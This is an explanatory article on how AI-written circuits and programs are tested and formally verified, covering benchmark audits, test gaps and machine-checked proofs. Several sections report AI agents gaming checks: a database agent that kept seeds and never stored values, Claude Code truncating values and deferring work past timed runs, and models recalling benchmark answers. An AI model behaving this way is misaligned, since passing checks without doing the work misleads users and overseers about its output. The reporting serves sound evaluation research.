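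A change to an existing circuit is easier to prove correct than a new design, because the old version can serve as the reference. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to code and keeps those that score best in automatic tests. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit used for matrix multiplication in Google's AI chips. The chip designers confirmed the new version was correct, and Google included it in an upcoming chip. Other design software later found the same saving independently. This shows that AI-made changes can reach commercial hardware, but the change was much smaller than designing a new processor.

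### How many designs pass their tests but fail a proof?

*RealBench* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared Verilog written by language models with human-written reference designs. On the existing RTLLM benchmark, 44.2 per cent of the GPT-4-Turbo designs that passed the tests failed a formal equivalence check.

The researchers then built a harder benchmark from real open-source hardware, including the modules of a small RISC-V processor. Its tests run every line of the reference code. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

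| Model | Passed the tests | Passed the equivalence check | Share of passing designs that failed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 9.4% | 4.4% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 10.9% | 8.8% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.8% | 10.8% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.0% | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| o1-preview | 13.3% | 13.3% | 0% |

Full line coverage therefore did not make the tests reliable for most of these models. The result for o1-preview comes from only one attempt at each of 60 modules, so it does not show that the model's passing designs are always correct. No model produced a complete working system, such as the whole processor.

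Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues (2025), in *NotSoTiny*, found a much larger gap. They removed one module from a real chip design and asked a model to write a replacement. Of the code that compiled, 95 to 97 per cent passed the project's own tests. But in an equivalence check, even the largest models' code matched the original in only 19 to 23 per cent of all attempts.

These figures probably overstate the number of faulty modules. The models had no specification and had to work out each module's purpose from the surrounding code, so a module could differ from the original in ways that did not matter to the rest of the chip. The tests were also unusually weak, with at most one explicit check of a result in half the projects. The equivalence checker was limited too, so the researchers kept only the 1,114 of their 3,062 tasks for which their standard procedure could show that the original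 module was equivalent to itself.

Newer models write much better Verilog. In *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement*, Li, Mandell and Pan (2026) gave 210 benchmark problems without known defects to Gemini 4 Argon, which passed the tests for 200 of them with a single attempt at each. Most of these problems are far smaller than a processor. The result comes from tests alone, so it does not show how many of the passing designs would fail a proof.

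### Proving each design step

Li and colleagues also built a system that proves a design correct as the model develops it. The model first turns the written requirements into a formal contract. It then proposes one design decision at a time, and the system applies each decision only after a verification tool called Dafny proves that it satisfies the contract.

One example is a circuit that finds the greatest common divisor of two positive numbers, a and b. The contract requires the greatest common divisor to stay the same throughout. The model's proposed design subtracts the smaller number from the larger. Dafny proves that this leaves the divisor unchanged and that a + b shrinks until the two numbers are equal, so the circuit must eventually reach the answer. If the proposal required a + b to shrink at every step, Dafny would reject it with the counterexample a = b.

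With Gemini 4 Argon, the system passed the tests for 201 of the 210 problems, about as many as the model alone passed. The system's advantage is that each design comes with a proof that it satisfies its contract. An engineer still has to confirm that the contract describes what the user wanted.

### When the tests or the documentation are wrong

The same researchers found defects in 26 of the 236 problems in three popular benchmarks. In nine of the defective problems, the written description contradicts the test, so a design that follows the description must fail. Agents that could see the test results while they worked passed as many as eight of these nine. The proof-based system passed none without access to the tests. It passed six after the researchers rewrote the descriptions to match the tests.

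A simulator can also report a failure when the logic is right. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) asked 12 language models to review hardware code and used test results to decide which designs were faulty. In 6 of its 120 design pairs, the failure came from how the simulator handled artificial delays or the start of a run. These six pairs accounted for half of the 118 cases in which a model seemed to have missed a bug.

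Language models can also write assertions, which are formal statements about how a circuit must behave. According to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026), researchers increasingly let models propose such material and use formal tools to check it. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) reports that of 167 AI-written assertions that reached formal verification, only 71 met the requirements and 86 were false alarms. The formal tool rejected all 86 by checking them against a reference version of the circuit.

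Many of the rejected assertions followed the documentation correctly. According to the documentation for a circuit that generates signal patterns, disabling a channel resets it at once, but in the design the channel stays active if someone disables it before the pattern is complete. This contradiction caused 31 of the false alarms. A newly generated processor has no trusted reference version, so an engineer would have to decide whether the documentation, the assertion or the circuit was wrong.

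## What do test suites show about programs written by AI?

A test suite shows that a program works in the situations its tests cover. Two audits of a leading benchmark for AI-written code estimated that about 11 and 20 per cent of accepted solutions were wrong. The benchmark's tests also rejected many correct solutions. Programs that pass can be wrong more often when a system keeps trying until something passes, or trains on the test results.

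### Wrong patches that pass

OpenAI's HumanEval benchmark, from 2021, asks a model to write 164 short Python functions and runs a few tests on each. In 2023, a project called EvalPlus added 80 times as many tests, according to *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Scores fell because the added tests found errors in functions that had passed the original ones.

SWE-bench, also from 2023, uses real software. Each task gives a model a project's code and a description of a problem, usually a bug report. The model writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) without seeing the tests. Some tests must fail before the patch and pass after it. Others must pass both times, to show that the patch hasn't broken anything else. OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by selecting 500 tasks from 1,699 candidates, after three engineers had reviewed each one.

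The project's developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, so they did not need tests that would distinguish every correct patch from every wrong one.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined passing patches from three AI tools. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original fix changed. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8 per cent of the patches failed.

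They then used differential testing, which means running two versions of a program on the same inputs and looking for differences. A language model tried to write tests that would pass with the AI's patch and fail with the human fix, or the reverse. These tests revealed a difference for 29.6 per cent of the patches. In SymPy, a Python library for algebra, a check for imaginary coordinates raised an error in one mode even when there were none. The human fix corrected the check, but the AI's patch skipped it in that mode, so SymPy would also accept points that had imaginary coordinates.

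A difference in behaviour is not always an error, because a bug report may allow both. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong. From this they estimate that about 11 per cent of all passing patches were wrong, and that these raised the tools' scores by about 6 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues' system first writes tests for lines near the fix that the existing tests never run. It then generates plausible but wrong patches and adds tests until those patches fail. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents, or 19.8 per cent, and the top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent. An earlier tool, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same patches, about 1 per cent, so the measured error rate depends heavily on which extra tests are used. *UTBoost* (2025) reports a rate of 15.7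 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, but it counts only patches for the 26 tasks where the tool had found weak tests.

Some of the 2,184 rejected patches may be correct. For 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests initially required patches to match details of the human fix, and the researchers had to correct them by hand. Leaving those tasks out reduces the rejections to 1,683, or 15 per cent of the patches. Yu and colleagues treat 53 out of 500 as their rate of false rejections, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with faulty new tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Yu's team also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error. In 47 the logic was wrong, and another 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

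One of the paper's examples could show either faulty patches or an unfair test. Django, a web framework, has to pass a database password to another program as text. The human fix converts the password to text first, but 25 AI patches left out this step. They would fail if someone had stored the password as a number, a case that the new test covers and the original did not. But the paper's summary of the task does not mention numeric passwords, so an auditor looking for unfair tests might object to the new test.

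All these patches date from 2025 or earlier, so the audits do not give an error rate for the newest models.

### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4 per cent of the tasks had serious faults. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that the description did not specify. One test, for instance, imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the bug report, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

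OpenAI chose these tasks because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16 per cent.

The audit also found that models had seen some of the answers. Every model OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or human fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't, and it recalled which Django version introduced it.

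OpenAI therefore recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken. Human engineers, five to a task, classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

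The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these have tests that are too weak, and in others a model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked only for tests that are too strict. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered no. In one flagged task, a date form should not crash when someone submits an enormous year. The test requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0", a value that doesn't appear in the bug report.

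The two models flagged 23 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35 per cent of those in SWE-Bench Pro as having overly strict tests. On tasks with known answers, they caught 89 per cent of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the sound ones. The top 30 agents solved an average of 31 per cent of the flagged Verified tasks, compared with 88 per cent of the others.

To check whether the failed patches were correct, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the flagged tests. Of the 2,186 patches that had failed, 61 per cent then passed. Some of these are probably wrong, because looser tests let more errors through. When the researchers had Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29 per cent of the failed patches passed.

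Counting the newly accepted patches would raise each agent's score by 7 to 12 percentage points. Yu and colleagues' stricter tests lowered scores by 14.6 points on average. The two kinds of error partly cancel, so an agent's total score may be roughly right even though the tests misjudge many individual patches.

### Why optimisation widens the gap

Suppose that each attempt at a task is right with probability p, and wrong but able to pass the tests with probability q. If a system keeps trying until something passes, the program it returns is wrong with probability

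q / (p + q)

The tests stay the same in the table below, but the task gets harder:

| Chance that an attempt is right | Chance that it is wrong but passes | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 2% | 17% |
| 1% | 2% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 95% |

On the hardest task, a single attempt would have only a 2 per cent chance of producing a wrong program that passes the tests. With unlimited attempts, the system almost always ends up with such a program. Tests that are adequate for checking one program can therefore be inadequate for choosing among thousands.

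Developers train coding models by rewarding them when their programs pass tests. A wrong program that passes earns the same reward as a correct one, so training favours whichever is easier to produce, which on hard problems may be a shortcut. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every frontier model tested tried to recover the answer to hard problems instead of working it out, even in a setting where the answer could not leak.

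The pressure is greater still if the score includes speed, because a program that skips part of its work is often faster.

### The database that did not store its data

Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) describe their system, Jitskit, in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*. It uses language-model agents to write a complete key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. The agents plan a design, write the code, test it and use the results to plan the next version. The main rule for correctness is that reading a key must return exactly the bytes last written under it. Versions that pass the correctness checks are then compared on speed.

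In one early run, the agents made no progress for about 12 rounds, and then their program's speed jumped about sixfold. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads values. The test data came from YCSB, a standard database benchmark, which computes each value from its key and a small seed. The agent had noticed this and written a program that kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on every read. The bytes were always right, so the program passed the checks without storing the values.

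The trick let the whole data set fit in memory, which is much faster than disk. In the paper's main experiments, the database holds 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 gigabytes. Seeds for that many values would take 4 gigabytes.

There are 2^800 possible 100-byte values, but for any one key a 16-byte seed can produce at most 2^128 of them. The program worked for those values but would have lost almost anything a customer tried to store. More tests using values from the same generator would never have exposed the problem.

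To prevent this, Liu and colleagues recommend building the test values from hidden randomness that changes with every run, so that a program can return them only if it has stored them. They also recommend tests that restart the database or leave it short of memory. Jitskit adds an auditor agent, which regularly reads the code for such tricks and writes tests to rule them out.

In another run, the agent exploited a pattern in the keys. They came from a record of real traffic at Meta and were closely packed whole numbers, so the program used each key directly as a position in memory. Different entries would have collided if the keys had been names or scattered numbers. The researchers accept that this design would be legitimate if a user had only closely packed whole numbers as keys and the specification included that restriction.

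They also gave the same 18 specifications to Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, running the model Claude Opus 4.7 without Jitskit's planner, critic or auditor. They describe four cases in which it got round the checks. In one, the program cut values to a fixed length. In another, it put off part of its work until after the timed run.

Further experiments with Jitskit had similar problems. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026) describes a 50-dollar run that exploited gaps in the written specification. Another run produced a fast database with a data race (a timing error between threads). The tests missed the error, and a person found it by reading the code.

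### When one model writes both the code and the tests

Suppose a model misreads 5 per cent of a program's requirements. If someone else writes the tests and independently misreads 5 per cent, both will misread about 1 requirement in 400. That rises to 1 in 20 if the model also writes the tests and repeats every misreading in them.

Using a second model from another company helps less than this calculation suggests. Aggarwal and Hu's final check included 112 tasks that human audits had found too strict. GPT-6.1 Sol failed to flag 7 of them and Claude Opus 5.5 failed to flag 12. If the models had erred independently, they would have shared about one miss, but Claude missed all seven that GPT missed. The models were judging tests rather than writing programs, and a few of the human labels may be wrong. Still, the result resembles the shared failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

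Hidden tests keep a model from passing just by fitting its code to the checks it can see. They do not help if the test author misunderstood the task, and they become much less useful once the answers are public, as on SWE-bench Verified.

A better safeguard is an oracle not derived from the new program, such as Spike for VerCore. In differential testing, this second implementation supplies the expected answer for any input a tool can generate. Burns, Elbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Code*, recommend using AI to translate existing programs into other languages, partly so that engineers can check diverse implementations against each other. If one model writes all the versions, though, they may agree on a wrong answer. When two versions disagree, someone still has to decide which is right. In Wang and colleagues' sample, fewer than a third of the patches that differed from the human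 fix were certainly wrong.

Property-based testing can also help, because a property written by a person doesn't inherit the model's misreading of the task. However, the inputs need as much care as the property. Jitskit's rule that a read must return the last value written was correct, but the program got round it because the values were predictable.

### What happens after the tests pass

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers reviewed AI-written patches for their own projects and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions. The study covered 296 patches, four maintainers and three projects, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The rejection rate is not an error rate, because a maintainer may reject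 a patch that works, for instance if it would be hard to maintain. The agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, also had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would.

Experience inside companies is more favourable. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software firm that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure was completed pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code, and the data cover 196,212 of them from 802 developers. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as AI-written. AI may not account for all of the increase. A more cautious estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

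Over the same period, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. That share should have risen if many of the AI-written changes had immediately caused serious trouble. The firm's ordinary checks therefore seem to have been enough to prevent a sudden drop in quality while output doubled. The study cannot show how much of this was due to the tests and how much to the reviews.

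Developers usually revert a change when it soon causes obvious trouble and is easy to undo. The revert rate misses faults that they repair with another change and wrong results that nobody notices. It would also be slow to reflect a fault that affects one request in ten million. He and colleagues acknowledge that the rate leaves out defects, incidents and the cost of maintaining the code. They estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests as a whole, but could not tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

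The revert figure is the share of pull requests that undo something, so it doesn't measure what share of AI-written changes someone later undid. The share stayed steady, but the total number of pull requests grew so much that the estimated number of reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold.

There were also fewer people looking for subtle faults. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a human reviewer's written comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

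### Software without a complete specification

Many developers rely on tests because they have nothing more complete to check a program against. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that for a messy real-world application, a full formal specification is often longer and harder to write than the program. Someone who specifies an online shop completely would have to decide what happens in thousands of cases, such as when a payment succeeds just as the last item sells out. The shop also depends on databases and libraries that have no formal specification.

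Descriptions in ordinary language leave gaps too. Burns and colleagues warn that unstated requirements get lost between what a person wants, the words that person uses and the code. Liu and colleagues say that any specification a person writes for a system like theirs will be incomplete. When they asked for a database with a memory budget of 8 gigabytes, the agent's first working version used all 8 before handling any requests and ran out of memory within 30 seconds. An engineer would have left some memory free without being told. After the researchers added a line about spare memory to the specification, the agent left about 15 per cent free.

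Running the program for half a minute exposed a requirement that nobody had thought to write down. Running a program tests it together with the machine, the operating system and the data, including assumptions its developers did not know they had made. A developer who finds a failure this way can turn it into a permanent test in a few minutes, without first specifying the rest of the program.

Even without a complete specification, developers can try to prove narrower properties, for example that a program never writes outside its own memory, whatever input it receives.

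## Can large AI-written programs be proved correct, and what does the proof leave open?

Language models can now write machine-checked proofs about real programs, and these proofs cover far more inputs than anyone could test. Most of the programs were written by people, and many of the proofs show only that a program never crashes. Models have also written some smaller programs together with their proofs. A program with a valid proof can still go wrong if its specification is too weak or if something the proof assumes is false.

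### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

OSS-Fuzz, a Google service, fuzzes open-source libraries to find crashes. Each library has one or more harnesses, which are short pieces of code that receive a string of bytes and pass it to the library, for instance as a file to decompress.

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem turned these harnesses into mathematical statements to prove. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries, most of it written by people.

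The project covered 239 harnesses. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the steps for each one:

1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into one program for a RISC-V processor. It adds checks that stop the program if it misuses memory or does something the C language leaves undefined.
2. Software combines this program with formal models of RISC-V and of Linux processes, and generates the statement that the program never crashes.
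3. Claude writes a proof of the statement, and the proof assistant Rocq checks every step.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the software generates a new statement for the patched version.

Each theorem covers every input smaller than 64 MB, with every memory layout and operating system response that the model allows. In all these cases, the program finishes normally, without memory errors or failed assertions (conditions written into the code to be checked as it runs). If a megabyte is 2^20 bytes, there are more than 2^536,000,000 inputs smaller than 64 MB, a number with over 161 million digits.

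The proof covers all these inputs by induction instead of checking each one, much as engineers do for circuits with memory. Suppose a program reads a file byte by byte. If its position starts within the file and no step can take it past the end, it stays within the file however long the file is.

The 64 MB limit is a setting that anyone can raise by generating a new statement and proving it. Until then, the proof can miss an error that occurs only with larger inputs. The Java sorting error described earlier needed a list of at least 67 million items, which would take up 64 MB even at one byte per item.

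With the checks from the first step, "never crashes" also rules out errors such as overflow. The absolute-value routine that fails for −2,147,483,648 would not pass if written in C, because negating that number overflows and C leaves the result undefined. But a routine that wrongly returned 0 for every number would pass unless the harness checked its answers.

Some harnesses do check answers. A harness for a compression library might compress its input, decompress the result and stop with an error if the output differs from the original. Proving that this harness never fails also proves that the library can recover every input under 64 MB.

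### What the project found and what it cost

While attempting the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years. Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to produce. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the example of a security flaw in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

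An agent that must prove a program never crashes could cheat by patching the program to do nothing. The project therefore penalised patches, gave the agent extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged and audited every patch. Where Claude changed a library, the theorem applies to the patched version, so users do not benefit until they install it.

Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs in total, according to the headline of Smith (2026). For one program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions, OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction.

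Before language models, formal verification took years of expert work. Lim and colleagues cite the operating-system kernel seL4, which took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. The comparison makes the new method look better than it should, because seL4's proof shows that the kernel meets its specification, which is much harder than showing that it won't crash. The new proofs also take a lot of computing. Lim and colleagues list three improvements that would help make verification routine: lowering the cost of running the model, reusing proofs about code that several libraries share, and extending the formal models to more kinds of processors and programs.

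AI agents have also helped prove stronger properties. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof about xv6, a small operating system used for teaching, together with a program running on it. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines. The work took 102 days, including building the proof framework from scratch, and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

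In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a researcher describes using Claude Opus 4.6 to write a 7,800-line correctness proof for part of a compiler in about 96 hours. Writing a comparable proof by hand had taken the researcher several months. The article also says that a Microsoft team used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures within weeks.

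### A proof about one way of using a library

Lim and colleagues, who have long worked on fuzzing, object that a fuzzing harness makes a poor specification. Its purpose is to feed random bytes into a library efficiently, so it usually calls the library's functions in one fixed order. A proof about the harness covers only that order, but other programs may call the functions differently.

They illustrate this with a small library of three functions, which open a data stream, read part of it and close it. The read function should limit each request to the number of bytes left, but it mistakenly uses the stream's total size as the limit. If a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then asks for another 40, the second read runs from position 40 to position 80, which is 16 bytes past the end.

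The harness reads only once, at the start of the stream. The number of bytes left there equals the total size, so the mistake has no effect and the no-crash theorem is true. The mistake appears when an ordinary program reads twice. The example shows that a bug can escape the proof this way, but not how many of the 123 libraries contain such a bug.

Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that turn the input bytes into any sequence of permitted calls. Calling the functions in random order would not work, because a program that misuses the library, for example by reading from a closed stream, may crash even if the library is correct. If a program makes ten reads of 0 to 64 bytes each, there are 65^10, or about 1.3 × 10^18, combinations of lengths. A theorem about all inputs to the new harness would cover all of these combinations, as well as longer and shorter sequences.

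A language-model agent uses the library's code and documentation to work out which calls are permitted. Lim and colleagues checked the agent's harnesses by hand and published them for 29 libraries. If a harness wrongly excluded a permitted call, the theorem would not cover that call. These harnesses are also harder to prove correct, because the proof must cover call sequences of any length and any state the library keeps between calls. Lim and colleagues have offered them as open challenges for AI provers.

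Even a harness that covers every permitted call may accept wrong answers. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about errors that break a program's unwritten rules, such as letting a user open someone else's file. These errors rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, so proving that those failures never occur does not rule out the errors.

### When AI writes both the program and the proof

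Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write an interpreter for the 47 instructions of a basic version of RISC-V. The interpreter runs RISC-V code by imitating a processor. Nobody intervened after Fang and Xiong supplied the requirements. In 30 minutes, the agents wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq, including both the code and its proofs. Another tool translated the code into 2,848 lines of C++.

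The agents first divided the program into two parts. One part calculates how each instruction changes the processor's registers and memory, which suits a proof assistant because the same starting state always gives the same result. The other part, written directly in C++, handles tasks such as input and output and has no proof.

The agents then listed what each instruction should do. For example, one jump instruction adds an offset to the value in a register, clears the lowest bit of the sum and jumps to the resulting address. It also stores the address of the following instruction so the program can return later. The agents proved that the interpreter computes both addresses correctly and leaves memory and all the other registers unchanged.

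The two addresses depend on the current position in the program, the register's value, the offset and the choice of registers, which together take up 86 bits. The proof covers every combination of these bits. Testing them all at a billion combinations a second would take about 2.5 billion years.

The finished interpreter also passed 265 tests and ran for 12 hours on 98.2 million fuzzing inputs without crashing or hanging. The fuzzing checked parts that the proof did not cover, such as the C++ code for input and output, but only for crashes and hangs. A language model wrote both the tests and the specification, so they could share a misreading of the RISC-V manual. Comparing the interpreter with an independently written simulator such as Spike would be a better check for such errors.

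Fang and Xiong gave the same task and time limit to a system built on Dafny, which tries to complete proofs automatically, and the system did not finish. They suggest that Rocq helped because it shows what remains to be proved when an attempt fails, while Dafny often just ran out of time. But they compared only one run of each.

OpenNET reports that the Anthropic project also used AI to generate an interpreter for part of Python, along with a proof that it matches a formal description of CPython, the standard Python interpreter. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random Python programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

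That leaves roughly 850 programs whose results differ despite the proof. If the proof is valid, any difference must come from the formal specification or something else the proof assumes. Running the two interpreters side by side therefore mainly tests the specification.

### Accepted proofs with little to prove

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, examined what "verified" means when a language model writes the specification too. They describe three "failure surfaces", which are places where the process can fail:

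- The verifier may reject the proof.
- The verifier may accept it, but the proof may not refer to the intended specification.
- The proof may refer to the specification, but the specification may not capture what the user wanted.

Many evaluations report only how often the verifier accepts the result. To show what this can hide, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a method published in 2025, in which a model writes a Dafny program that is then translated into Python. They tested Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming problems, with ten attempts at each problem.

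A postcondition states what must be true when a piece of code finishes. In Dafny, it might require the result to be the largest number in a list. Vempaty and colleagues counted how many accepted programs had any postcondition, and how many had a postcondition that referred to a predicate or function defined in the separate specification.

| Problem set | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to the specification |
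|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

Without a postcondition, Dafny still proves some useful properties, such as that the program always finishes, but not that it gives the right answer. The method's instructions included examples of correct answers, but Dafny assumes these during the proof and checks them only when the program runs.

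Dafny's acceptance was weak evidence of correctness in this case. It accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 HumanEval programs, but only 1,270 passed a stricter set of tests, so at least 355 accepted programs, or 22 per cent, failed.

The 1.9 per cent figure counts only programs whose postconditions refer to a separate definition, so it can leave out meaningful proofs. For example, a postcondition requiring the result to be exactly twice the input completely specifies a doubling function but would not count. The figure could also include a postcondition that refers to a definition that accepts every answer. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge this caveat and say that the low figure probably reflects the instructions the model received, because the examples in those instructions had no postconditions. The 5.3 per cent figure includes every program with a postcondition of any kind, so it does not depend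 on separate definitions.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own stricter system, which rejects any proof that does not refer to the specification. On one set of problems, it produced 1,080 fully verified Rust programs from 2,080 attempts, but 124 of those programs (11.5 per cent) failed hidden tests. On a harder set, it produced 1,545 verified programs from 6,870 attempts, and 229 of them (14.8 per cent) failed.

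Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests, but a weak specification can certainly cause them. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, and the specification requires only that the result is not negative. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, so the verifier will accept it even though 0 is the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7.

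Testing specifications directly can expose weak ones. A tool turns the postcondition into a short program, then checks that it accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones. On the harder set, 1,316 programs passed the verifier and the hidden tests, but only 535 of them had specifications that also passed this check and a similar comparison of the conditions placed on inputs. Many specifications were therefore inadequate even though the programs worked on the test cases.

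### Errors outside the proof

The trusted base of a proof is everything that has to be right for the result to hold in practice. For the 123 libraries, it includes the harnesses, the models of RISC-V and Linux, Rocq, and the computer that runs Rocq. The models cover only single-threaded programs and do not include dynamic linking, in which a program loads shared code when it starts. They also assume the hardware works correctly.

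zlib is a widely used method of data compression. A presentation from Lean (2026) includes a theorem about a version written in the proof assistant's own language, which is also a programming language. The theorem states that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original, provided the data fit within a chosen size limit.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a researcher fuzzed a verified version of zlib and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use for tasks such as allocating memory. A buffer overflow is an access beyond the end of a block of memory. The theorem covered the compression and decompression functions, so the overflow did not contradict it, but anyone who runs the program also relies on the runtime. The error could also affect other Lean programs, which use the same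 runtime.

The round-trip theorem doesn't guarantee that the program compresses anything, because two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. It also doesn't cover what the decompressor does with a damaged or malicious file that the compressor could never have produced. A proof that the code follows the published description of the format can rule out more of these problems. According to OpenNET, Claude was also used for such a proof about the zlib code in the Linux kernel.

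A proof about a compiled program covers the instructions that the processor runs, so it does not rely on trusting the compiler or the runtime. The 123-library project proved properties of compiled RISC-V programs, but most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which run different machine code. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a proof that covers an entire x86 program running on Linux. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind, and notes that x86 is considerably harder to model than RISC-V.

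A proof about compiled code relies instead on a model of the processor, which can also be wrong. The xv6 project found a bug in Sail RISC-V, the widely used formal model it relied on, and another in the tool that translates Sail models into Lean.

Correctness proofs for SP1 also depend on such translations. SP1 produces short cryptographic proofs that a RISC-V program ran correctly, so that other people don't have to run it again. It represents each step of the program as a set of equations, called constraints. The Ethereum Foundation describes Lean proofs that some of these constraints correctly implement RISC-V. The Lean proofs assume, among other things, that the constraints were translated correctly from the programming language Rust into Lean, and the RISC-V model from Sail into Lean. The bug that the xv6 team found was in the kind of tool the Lean proofs depend on, though it may not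 have affected them.

Proof checkers can have bugs as well. Several groups have written their own versions of Lean's proof checker in different programming languages. If two versions disagree about a proof, at least one must be wrong.

Testing remains useful for the trusted base. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker for use inside the Linux kernel, with a proof that it accepts only valid proofs. Its developers still fuzzed it on about 64 million altered proofs, because the theorem relies on a mathematical model of how C programs behave, while the checker itself runs as machine code produced by an ordinary compiler. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory in these tests. The developers also ran an older, unverified checker on the same inputs and compared its verdicts with Keel's to look for errors in the older checker.

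### Cheap proofs and the case for testing

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would soon make formal verification much cheaper and more widely used. Language models often make mistakes, but a proof checker rejects invalid proofs, and the model can then try again. Kleppmann would therefore prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, has also argued for proving AI-written software correct.

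The 2026 projects support the prediction that language models would reduce the effort of proving programs correct. The models produced proofs that would once have taken experts months or years, and the xv6 researchers did not need to inspect theirs because Rocq had checked every step.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that AI has changed what is practical to prove, but argue that the hard part is now deciding what to prove. They discuss an example from Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had a model describe some of the company's software in Lean, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not establish that the software is correct, because the proofs are about the model's description of the software, which may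 leave out a detail or misstate what the software should do.

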